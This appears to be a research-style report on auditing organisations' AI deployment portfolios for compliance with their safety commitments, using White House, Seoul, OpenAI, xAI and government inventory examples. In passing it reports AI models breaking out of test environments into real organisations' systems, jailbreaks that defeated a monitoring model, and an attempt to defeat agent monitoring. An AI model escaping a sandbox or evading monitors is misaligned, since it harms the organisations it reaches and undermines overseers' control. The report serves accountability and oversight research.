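# Auditing a whole portfolio of AI deployments after the fact: did they meet the stated safety commitments?

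## What a portfolio audit asks that an incident investigation cannot

Companies and governments that run AI systems often make public promises about safety. A developer may promise to test a model before release, and a ministry may promise to study how a system affects people before officials rely on it. A portfolio audit checks afterwards whether an organisation kept such promises across all the AI systems it ran, including the many that never caused trouble. Few such audits exist, and anyone who attempts one has to assemble the method from studies that track corporate commitments, the practice of state audit offices (which check how governments spend and administer), statistics, and programme evaluation (social research on whether public programmes work).

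A *deployment* is one AI system put to one use by an identifiable operator over a stated period. A language model that drafts letters in one office and ranks job applicants in another counts as two deployments, because the risks and the people answerable for them differ. Use inside the organisation also counts, because harm can arise even when a model never reaches an outside customer (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). A *portfolio* is all the deployments for which one company or government body is responsible in the period under audit. A *commitment* is a public statement, voluntary or legally required, that the organisation will follow a safety practice.

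A hypothetical ministry keeps a register of its AI systems, which lists 400. A check finds another 30. Of these 430 systems, 60 are high-impact, meaning that people's rights or safety depend heavily on their output. Each system has a single use, so it counts as one deployment. The ministry has promised that staff will complete a written impact assessment before any high-impact system goes into use. One of the 60 scores benefit claims for likely fraud, and the ministry suspends payment on claims with high scores.

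### Compliance, adequacy and effectiveness

Compliance means that the organisation did what it said it would do. An auditor checking the fraud system looks for a completed assessment dated before the system went live. Across the portfolio, the auditor counts how many of the 60 systems have one.

A promised practice is adequate if following it faithfully would keep the risk acceptable. Suppose the ministry's assessment form covers privacy and data security but has no question about how often a system flags an honest claimant. Staff could fill in the form on time for all 60 systems and still leave families without money. Checking the dates on the forms would not reveal this problem. Someone has to judge the risk and how much of it is tolerable.

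A commitment is effective if it made outcomes better than they would have been without it. Suppose wrongful suspensions fell by a third in the year after the ministry promised assessments. The assessments may have caused the drop, but the ministry may also have hired more caseworkers that year or scrapped its worst system to save money. To separate these effects, an evaluator needs to estimate the counterfactual, what would have happened had the ministry promised nothing, which is usually the hardest part of the evaluation.

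An organisation can do well on one of these and badly on another. The ministry might comply perfectly with a weak promise, or skip a fifth of its assessments and still prevent a lot of harm with the rest. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explicitly distinguishes compliance from adequacy and confines its proposal to compliance. It also warns that an inaccurate review can create a false sense of security. An accurate one could do the same if readers take "the ministry kept its promise" to mean "the ministry's systems are safe".

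### Why one investigated case cannot stand for the rest

Suppose a newspaper reports that the fraud system cut off several hundred honest claimants. The minister orders an investigation, and the investigators find that nobody did the impact assessment. Since the ministry promised an assessment for every high-impact system, that one omission proves it broke its promise. But the investigators can't tell from that omission alone whether the ministry missed one assessment in 60 or all of them.

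The case is also a poor guide to the other 59 because it came to light by going wrong. Suppose 12 of the 60 systems lack an assessment, and that in a given year a system without one has a 10% chance of a public failure, against 2% for a system with one. The expected number of failures is 12 × 0.10 = 1.2 among the unassessed systems and 48 × 0.02 = 0.96 among the assessed, so about 56% of failures (1.2 out of 2.16) come from unassessed systems. Anyone who judged the ministry by its public failures would put its compliance at about 44%, when it had assessed 80% of its systems. About eleven of the twelve breaches would lead to no public failure that year, so no incident investigation would examine them.

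An evaluator could use the 10% and the 2% to judge effectiveness, though with care, since the ministry may have skipped the assessment on exactly its riskiest systems. Calculating either rate requires a count of the systems that did *not* fail, which the file on one incident doesn't contain.

Collecting many incidents does not fix this. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public incident database. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to recognise it as an AI failure, a record has to survive and reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definitions. The biases at these stages multiply. If each filter let through half of the harms that reached it, one in 64 would end up in the database. As an example of a harm that never gets there, the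 paper describes a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that penalises residents of certain postcodes until its owner replaces it for other reasons.

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on press reports, is neither complete nor representative. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. A ministry's back-office software is very unlike the systems these databases tend to record. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the most direct way to get the missing denominators is to use the deploying organisations' own data, including their logs of near misses, which are failures that someone caught before they took effect.

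The AI developer Anthropic carried out a search of this kind in July 2026, after its competitor OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of 141,006 past test runs found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which its Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything, so neither could have reported the harm.

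Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, a rate that nobody could calculate from the incidents alone. Its accuracy depends on a complete list of transcripts, and the first search had left out a set. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, found in that set. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe.

The investigators could explain the incidents, which a count could not have done. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had left the test machines connected to the internet, while the instructions told the models they had no connection. In July Anthropic thought this was closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. After a closer study it changed its mind and also blamed the models for discounting evidence that the systems were real and for pursuing the task recklessly.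 An auditor with 430 deployments to review cannot study each one that closely. The audit may establish that 12 assessments are missing without showing why, or whether an assessment would have stopped the fraud system from cutting off the wrong people.

### The promises open to audit

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. Seven signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. As set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised:

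- red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses;
- work towards sharing information about risks with governments and one another;
- protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- rewards or similar schemes for outsiders who report flaws;
- ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- public reports on what their models can and cannot do;
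- research on risks to society;
- work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

Where the July White House commitments mention particular models, they cover only models more powerful than any then on the market, which excludes GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor who overlooked that clause would mark companies down for things they never promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody created a mechanism to monitor whether the companies followed through.

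Sixteen companies made a further set of promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to publish a safety framework and to define thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable. If no safeguard can keep a model below the thresholds, the company is not to develop or deploy it. Companies also agreed to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in judging whether the framework is adequate and whether the company follows it.

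A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Much of it is conditional. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer tightens security and restricts access. Most frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously, so many of a company's everyday deployments may not be covered by any framework commitment. Frameworks also change quickly, so an auditor has to compare each decision with the version in force that day. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's framework from February 2026 onwards.

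The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires most federal agencies to list their AI uses every year. It calls a use high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies must test a high-impact use and assess its impact before deployment, and must safely stop it if it does not meet OMB's minimum practices. Short pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

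FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported how 28 agencies had responded to the April 3, 2026 compliance deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses. The Department of Energy relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, which released them from the requirements. The new labels may have been correct. An auditor who compares this year's list with last year's would almost certainly notice the change, but an investigator who waits for an incident would have no reason to check it.

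### Audits, reviews and evaluations

The literature uses the word "audit" inconsistently. Homewood and colleagues call an assessment a compliance *review* when the standard is voluntary, often one the organisation set for itself, and a compliance *audit* when the standard is legally required. They add that audits tend to follow more formal procedures and give more assurance. Brundage and colleagues emphasise evidence, defining an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. Their definition suits a portfolio audit better because most of the promises at issue are voluntary and the difficulty is checking them rigorously.

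They also want auditors to look at the whole organisation, because a judgement that is sound for one component can be wrong for the company. But their proposal applies only to developers of the most capable AI, so it would not cover the ministry, which uses systems that others built.

Programme evaluation includes a check on effects, which an audit of records lacks. An evaluator of a job-training scheme checks whether staff ran the courses as planned, and then whether the trainees found more work than they would have found anyway. Evaluating a safety commitment in the same way means checking whether people carried it out, and then whether it changed anything for those exposed to the risk.

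Very little portfolio auditing has happened so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, finds that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks "remain limited" because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and no standardised external audits exist. It also lists as an evidence gap how far companies are meeting their voluntary commitments and what gets in the way. The White House Accord of September 2026 and an Illinois audit law may change this. Outsiders with access to confidential material have done some serious work, but on one document or system at a time. In March 2026, for instance, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and published the results of a three-week attempt by one of METR's staff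 to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

In a full audit of the example ministry, the auditors first rewrite each promise as a criterion, a question that evidence can answer, such as whether staff completed the assessment before the system went live. They list every deployment, which raises the count from 400 systems to 430. They choose which ones to examine, perhaps all 60 high-impact systems and a random sample of the other 370. They gather evidence on each, score it against the criteria, and count the deviations, the deployments that fail a criterion. They measure harm across the portfolio relative to exposure, the amount of use over which incidents occurred. They estimate what the promises changed by comparing with similar systems or periods where they can find them, and by tracing causes step by step where they cannot. Finally, they publish the findings with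 an assurance level, which is how much confidence the conclusions deserve given the auditors' access.

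## Turning promises into criteria that can be checked

The example ministry's promise is one sentence long, but a developer's safety framework can run to more than twenty pages and mix promises with definitions and explanations. The developer may also have rewritten it since the deployment under audit began. Before looking at any evidence, an auditor has to establish which version was in force and turn its promises into questions that can be answered.

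### Finding the words that were in force

The auditor starts by collecting every version of the text, including withdrawn ones. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, did this for the twelve developers that published safety frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit, and an auditor could copy the procedure. Zhu looked first at each developer's own pages and version histories, then at its announcements, then at the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. Zhu used outsiders' lists as leads, but never as the only proof that a version existed. Zhu stored each file with a hash, a string of characters computed from the file that changes with any edit. The collection holds 43 framework texts and nine companion documents. Zhu could not retrieve three other versions that are known to have existed.

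In nine cases, a developer replaced a file with changed text but kept the same web address or version number, and two of those replacements materially changed commitments. An audit file that records only "version 2 applied" may therefore not show which text applied, so it should also give the date and the hash.

The auditor then matches each deployment to the version of the commitments that applied to it. For a promise that must be met once, such as an assessment before launch, this is the version in force on the launch date. A continuing promise, such as monitoring a system, changes whenever its text is revised, so a system that ran for two years may have had to meet several standards in turn.

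Launch dates also need care. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers both new models and significant changes to how OpenAI deploys existing ones, so one product can have several launch dates. Some of the framework's duties begin with release outside the company, while others begin with "large-scale internal deployment", which may start earlier.

A dispute over Google's Gemini 3 concerned whether an update needed its own evaluations. Google's framework commits it to evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated the model's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google first said the older model's evaluations applied,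 then said on a second inquiry that it had run additional ones. An auditor who treated the update as part of the original launch would not have asked for those additional evaluations.

Some companies also have more than one framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework beside its older Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the compliance framework significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. A deployment could satisfy one document and fail the other, so each criterion has to name its source. Even that may not be enough for past deployments, because Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework, and outsiders cannot check the remaining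 changelog against those texts.

### What an auditor misses with only the current text

Zhu mainly asked how much a reader would learn about a revision from the developer's own changelog, announcement or marked-up copy. Zhu traced 710 commitment instances across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer must disclose, or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" was therefore material, while renumbering a section was not.

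Each material change then went into one of three groups. It was *announced* if the developer's account told the reader that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It was *partially announced* if the account pointed to the commitment, or to the class it belonged to, without conveying what had happened to it. Otherwise it was *silent*. With M material changes, of which S were silent and P partially announced, the silent revision rate has two forms:

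- strict rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient rate = S / M

Four of the twelve pairs belonged to the developer xAI, which published no account of its revisions, so they have no rate. In the other eight, M was 392, S was 118 and P was 134. The strict rate, (S + P)/M, is 252/392, or 64%, and the lenient rate, S/M, is 118/392, or 30%. The rates differ because only the strict one counts the P changes, about a third of the total, in which the developer said roughly where something had moved but left the reader to find it.

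Excluding wholly new commitments, 75% of material changes across the twelve pairs weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. For instance, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, "e.g. 2x", relative to the rates of 2020–2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates", and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since people who write changelogs may simply be most eager to describe what they have added.

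A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, removes most of the problem of silent changes. Zhu counts every redlined revision as having none, and tested this assumption on one of Anthropic's. The redline showed all five material changes, while the prose accounts published with it failed to disclose two of them on the strict reading. But Anthropic did not redline its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, and 58 of its 86 material changes were silent on the strict reading.

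These percentages depend on how finely one divides the text. Counting by section instead of by commitment lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The percentages also depend on language models, since a Claude model did the first pass of coding. Zhu then adjudicated the doubtful rows, but no other human coded anything independently. Two further Claude models coded a sample of fifty and agreed well with Zhu about whether a change was material and which way it went. They agreed less well on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent, with Krippendorff's alpha at only 0.59 and 0.60. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

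Most of that disagreement concerned the line between announced and partially announced, which affects only the strict rate. Raw agreement was 94% on whether the account had pointed to the change at all, so the lenient rate of 30% is more reliable than the strict rate of 64%. All the coders were from Anthropic's model family and may share blind spots, and 165 of the 392 changes came from Anthropic's own framework. Human coders using the released codebook could determine how much this matters.

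For an auditor, the exact rate matters less than the direction. Zhu points out that anyone who works only from the current text accepts every silent change as part of the baseline. Take again the 12 of the ministry's 60 high-impact systems that went live without an impact assessment. Suppose the ministry first promised to assess systems *before* use, then changed this to *within six months* of first use. Five of the 12 launched under the old wording, and staff finished their assessments within six months. Judged by the version in force at launch, the ministry has 12 deviations and 80% compliance. Judged by the current text, it has seven deviations and 88% compliance, and the auditor could not detect the difference from that text alone.

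### From a sentence to a criterion

Once the auditor has the right text, they split it into single commitments. Zhu's codebook has a usable test for this. A sentence counts as a commitment if its grammatical subject is the company or a named role within it, and if it either contains a verb of commitment such as "will", "aim" or "may", or describes a standing practice in the present tense. The verbs differ in strength, so an auditor who scores "may" as "will" holds the company to a promise it didn't make. "Must" and "will" are the strongest, followed by "intend" and "expect", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend".

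One sentence often contains several commitments. OpenAI's framework says that for major deployments it will publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations in each risk category it tracks, its reasoning for deploying, and any other decisive context. A company could publish three of these and leave out the fourth. Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators for the same reason. Because finer splitting changes the final percentage, the auditor should fix the list before seeing any evidence. Otherwise the auditor could raise the percentage by splitting the promises the organisation kept and combining the ones it broke.

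For each commitment, the auditor then writes down who must act, which deployments it covers, what triggers it, what must happen and by when, and what evidence would be enough. The table does this for a vague commitment from OpenAI's framework and a precise one from xAI's, as Gallagher reports it.

| | OpenAI (vague) | xAI (precise) |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment | No deployment of a model that lies more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark |
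| Actor | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides | xAI |
| Scope | Models within the framework that reach the "High" capability level | Any model, on a plain reading |
| Trigger | A finding that the model has reached High | A plan to deploy |
| Action | Assess the safeguards and find them sufficient | Run MASK, and hold the model back if it scores above 50% |
| Deadline | Before deployment | Before deployment |
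| Sufficient evidence | A dated safeguards report and a dated written finding | The score, the test settings and the release date |

The OpenAI criterion would be "Before deployment, did the Safety Advisory Group find in writing that the safeguards were sufficient, after considering a report on the routes to harm, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the remaining risk?" An auditor with access to the files can answer that, but the answer will not establish that the risk was small enough, because the framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently".

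OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on a coding model, shows how much compliance can differ from adequacy. OpenAI's advisory group found the safeguards against cyber misuse sufficient. But outside testers had found six "universal jailbreaks", methods of getting past the monitoring model that worked on all six harmful requests in the test, and the UK's AI Security Institute had built another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that the testers' jailbreaks need not block the launch, because the monitoring model was only one layer of protection and OpenAI would keep fixing the gaps. That judgement may be right, but it concerns adequacy. An auditor checking compliance would record that the group made its finding and list the jailbreaks for an adequacy review. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable,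 which would let auditors check more of these questions.

Even a numeric criterion can leave its scope unclear. One week after publishing the MASK threshold, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had scored 71.9%. Gallagher reports that xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was built for coding. The disagreement was about whether the threshold covered the model, since nobody disputed the score. An auditor who had written only "MASK score below 50%" would have had no basis for resolving it.

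### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The best-documented argument over the wording of a framework began when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, the lower of the framework's two danger levels. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but applied the label as a precaution because it could not rule out that it did.

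Version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, sets out the consequences in a table, with one column listing the safeguards each level requires. For High cyber capability, these include safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, before "large-scale internal deployment". That entry has no further condition. According to a neighbouring column on risk, a model able to get around OpenAI's technical controls could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine the company's ability to manage all other risks. Long-range autonomy is roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

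The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the safeguards column literally. On that reading, High cyber capability triggers the safeguards. OpenAI had labelled the model High, and the safeguards appeared to be missing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law as well as its promise.

In its system card, OpenAI reads the two columns together. It concedes that the wording is "ambiguous" but says it meant the safeguards to apply only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes a spokesperson as saying, based on proxy tests and internal expert judgement, that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied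 that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Midas Project has the stronger argument about the text. A reader would look for OpenAI's obligations in the column headed as safeguard guidelines, and the condition is not there. But the doubt predates this dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post written when version 2 came out, listed misalignment safeguards as "probably" among the consequences of High cyber capability.

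A second passage, in the framework's table of less developed risk categories, adds to the ambiguity. The entry for long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High in *any* tracked category. Read literally, this would also have applied to OpenAI's earlier models, which OpenAI had treated as High in biology. But the column is headed "potential response", and because the entry is in the autonomy row, it could just as well assume that the model already has long-range autonomy.

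An auditor does not have to pick a winner before scoring. Each reading becomes its own criterion, with its own evidence:

| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High cyber capability | High cyber capability together with long-range autonomy |
| Did the model meet it? | Yes, if a precautionary label counts | OpenAI says no, but it had no robust test or threshold for autonomy |
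| Were the safeguards in place? | Apparently not: OpenAI calls its monitoring inadequate for this purpose | Not required unless the model met the trigger |
| Score | Probable deviation | Not triggered, according to OpenAI; not confirmed |

The third row relies on OpenAI's system card, which says the company was monitoring internal use of the model asynchronously. Such monitoring could not prevent harm in the way a safeguards report on internal deployment would require. The auditor would still have to find out whether OpenAI had other safeguards it did not describe, and how widely staff were using the model, since the promise concerns only *large-scale* internal deployment.

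OpenAI's reading also has a problem, because an organisation can always declare a condition unmet if nobody can test it. The framework allows a report on misalignment safeguards to argue that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. Even on the Midas Project's reading, then, OpenAI might have complied by writing down that argument and having its advisory group test it. In practice, the two readings differ largely over whether the company had to make the case for low autonomy in a formal report before wide internal use, or could rely on its own conclusion.

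Across a portfolio, the disputed clause produces a range of compliance results. If 20 deployments reach High cyber capability and four of them lack both the safeguards and any demonstrated autonomy, the auditor reports 16 of 20 as compliant on one reading and 20 of 20 on the other, and explains which reading they prefer and why. A sensible default is the meaning a careful outsider would have taken from the text on the launch date. A clarification published with the launch, like OpenAI's, is evidence of what the company intended. It can bind later deployments, but applying it to the launch it accompanied would let the organisation change the criterion after seeing the result.

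### What happened to the clause after February

The facts on which OpenAI's reading relied changed in July 2026. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model trained for long-running tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use. Existing evaluations had missed these failures, and OpenAI paused access to the model. The same week, OpenAI disclosed the break-out in which two of its models got into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, asking where the safeguards were now that a model "clearly has long-range autonomy".

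On that evidence the two readings nearly agree, because a model with High cyber capability that works for days without direction meets both triggers. But neither case is obviously a large-scale internal deployment, since OpenAI described the use of its long-running model as limited and the break-out happened during a test. The auditor would need usage records for each model before scoring anything.

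The break-out also raised the question of whether a model had reached *Critical*, the framework's higher level. A model qualifies in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. The framework is unusually clear that OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Johnston thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading, but conceded that "all severity levels" might require a more serious class of flaw than the break-out had involved. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the threshold.

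OpenAI soon had to answer the question for another model. On 7 August it recognised that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical, and it said so on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September. OpenAI released the model two days later with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

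OpenAI said in its August statement that some training and evaluation of Astra met the new security requirements while a significant number of workloads remained paused, so development had not stopped altogether. This may not be a breach, because the framework requires a halt to further development only until OpenAI has *specified* the standards, and the company may have done so early in August. OpenAI might also argue that a model which "may" be Critical has not yet triggered the clause. The criterion would therefore rest on three dated records, which would settle most of the question: when OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, when it wrote down a Critical standard, and what training of Astra took place in between.

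In the framework, OpenAI also said that it *expected* to update the document before any model became Critical. Zhu's collection, assembled around the time of the designation, contains no version after the second. On Zhu's ladder, "expect" is one rung below "will", so an auditor would record a missed expectation rather than a broken promise.

In February, OpenAI said that future versions of the framework would make the disputed wording more explicit. In August, it said it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together, and disclosed that its monitoring had not covered every training run and use of a model with tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-out. If staff cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.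 In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring among its measures for internal deployment. These measures may be stronger than anything the February dispute was about, but an auditor would apply them only from the dates they took effect and would not change the February score.

### As written, as controls or as processes

Homewood and colleagues set out three options for how much of the framework a reviewer rewrites. The reviewer can use the framework as it stands. The reviewer can also translate it into a list of controls, which are specific safeguards or steps, and check whether the company has implemented each one. Or the reviewer can translate it into processes and check whether each has reached a target level of maturity. The maturity scale might run from improvised, through documented, to routinely measured and improved.

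Using the commitment's text as written takes the least work and adds nothing to what the organisation promised. This works for a commitment like xAI's threshold, except for its scope. But reviewers have to interpret wording like "sufficiently minimize" or the disputed cyber clause, and this approach leaves their interpretations unrecorded. Two reviewers can then reach different verdicts without anyone seeing why, and even one reviewer's interpretation may drift over hundreds of deployments.

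Controls make the interpretation of a commitment explicit and produce yes-or-no answers that an auditor can count. But a list of controls can require more or less than the commitment did. For the ministry, "an assessment exists" and "its date is earlier than the launch date" both follow from the commitment. "A senior official signed it" would be a sensible requirement but does not follow from the commitment, so a system that fails only that control has not broken the promise. A list is too lenient if every control checks whether a document exists and none checks whether it covers what the promise said it would.

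Maturity ratings suit ongoing work that one team does for many deployments, such as monitoring. They can distinguish a monitoring system that staff check irregularly from one that pages somebody within half an hour, whereas a yes-or-no control might score both the same. But organisations rarely promise a maturity level, so a reviewer who demands level three is usually setting their own standard. A rating for the monitoring team also doesn't show which of 60 systems the team missed.

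Homewood and colleagues match the options to how thorough a company wants its review to be. Their minimalist review uses the framework as written, the more ambitious one uses a light set of controls, and the comprehensive one uses a full set. None of the three uses maturity ratings. That order probably suits a portfolio audit, because the audit has to count deviations and only controls let it do so for each deployment. The ministry's auditor would apply the two assessment controls to all 60 high-impact systems. If the ministry had also promised to monitor those systems, a maturity rating for the monitoring team could be reported beside that count but not included in it.

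## Listing every deployment, including those nobody registered

Before the ministry's auditor can apply those controls to the 60 high-impact systems, they have to identify the systems and confirm the count. The ministry's own register is the obvious place to start, but it is complete only if staff know that they have an AI system and that the rules cover it. Staff who don't have probably skipped the impact assessment too, so leaving out unregistered systems tends to make the ministry look better than it is.

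### Models, products, uses and versions

An auditor can count models, products, uses or versions, and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose the ministry's 60 high-impact systems run on 20 models and, as before, 12 of the systems lack an impact assessment. A model passes only if every system running on it has an assessment.

| Unit | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 48 of 60 systems have an assessment | 80% |
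| Model | The 12 unassessed systems share two models, so 18 of 20 pass | 90% |
| Model | The 12 are spread over ten models, so 10 of 20 pass | 50% |
| Version | Each system had three versions, and staff assessed only the first version of 48 systems | 27% |

Counting versions is fair only if the ministry promised to assess updates as well as launches. Counting deployments suits most safety promises, because the risks differ from use to use. For a promise to protect model weights, the auditor should count models, since one theft exposes every product that runs on the model. The auditor can give each deployment its own row, with columns for the model, product and version, and regroup the rows for each criterion.

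The US tax agency, the IRS, listed three uses of one AI tool as a single inventory entry, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The IRS developed the tool to help select tax returns for research audits, and two other business units now use it to choose whom to audit for suspected non-compliance. IRS officials considered this one use because the goals were similar. GAO wanted separate entries because each use has its own start date and risks and may or may not be high-impact. GAO's approach is better for auditing safety commitments, because with a single entry, an assessment of the research use would appear to cover the other two.

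The UK government reached a similar position in 2024, when it revised the template that public bodies use to describe their algorithms. According to the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024), the new template separates information about models and datasets more clearly, so it is easier to apply to off-the-shelf models with several uses.

US agencies don't have to list every deployment of everyday software separately. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) names 20 common uses, such as drafting documents and generating code, that an agency may report once however many offices have them. High-impact uses still need their own entries. This saves a lot of paperwork, but a single entry can conceal how widely a tool is used. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes an OMB official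 as saying that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. An auditor should visit some of the offices covered by such an entry to see what staff actually use the tool for.

### What belongs on a company's list

If a company has no register, the auditor builds a list of deployments from release notes, access logs, customer accounts and records of who used the company's computers for what. An audit of only the flagship model would miss most of what follows.

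The list should include internal use, which usually comes before public release, because some safety commitments, including some of OpenAI's, already apply to it. The list should also include test runs. Anthropic's first search missed a set of them, so the auditor should ask the company being audited how it knows that its logs are complete.

A research preview is an early release that the developer labels as unfinished. The auditor lists it because people outside the company use it. If the commitment exempts previews, the auditor marks the row as exempt and cites the exemption's wording. Leaving out exempt previews would hide even one that ran for a year with millions of users.

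Retired models belong on the list if they ran at any time during the audit period. Otherwise a company could improve its score by withdrawing its worst deployments shortly before the auditor arrives. Records of retired models are also the most likely to disappear, which is a reason to list those models early.

Products that customers build are harder to list. A developer often sells access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model. If a customer builds a hiring tool this way, the customer operates the tool, and the developer may see only an account name and a volume of requests. How detailed the developer's list must be depends on what the developer promised. If it promised to test the model before release, a single row for the API service is enough. If it promised to stop customers from using the model in forbidden ways, the auditor needs the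 list of accounts and has to examine some of them. The hiring tool also belongs in the customer's own portfolio, under the customer's promises. Listing it twice is a problem only if someone adds the two portfolios together.

Customers can also be unaware that a vendor uses AI. The IRS used a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology, and IRS officials told GAO they did not know that ID.me was using AI.

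### Pilots, bought-in software and withdrawn systems

Government agencies face the same problem but use different labels. OMB requires them to list AI uses that are in development, in a pilot, in operation or retired, whether staff built or bought the software, and even if the AI is one function of a larger program. Agencies that are unsure whether to list a use should include it. They must also list pilots that are exempt from the safety practices.

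An agency has to list a retired AI use only in the inventory for the following year, and can then drop it. An auditor covering three years therefore needs all three inventories. Some uses appear in none of them, because the rules exempt the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most basic research.

The published inventory is shorter still, since agencies may withhold sensitive entries. At the end of 2024, the IRS had 107 uses in its internal inventory and 49 in the public one, according to GAO. An outsider using only the public list would have seen less than half of the portfolio. OMB forbids agencies to withhold an entry merely to avoid embarrassment, but checking whether they comply requires access to the internal list.

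### The Dutch survey of 2024

The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms closely in 2022, and in 2024 it asked 70 government organisations what AI they had. The court's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* reports 433 systems, of which only 5% were in the government's public Algorithm Register.

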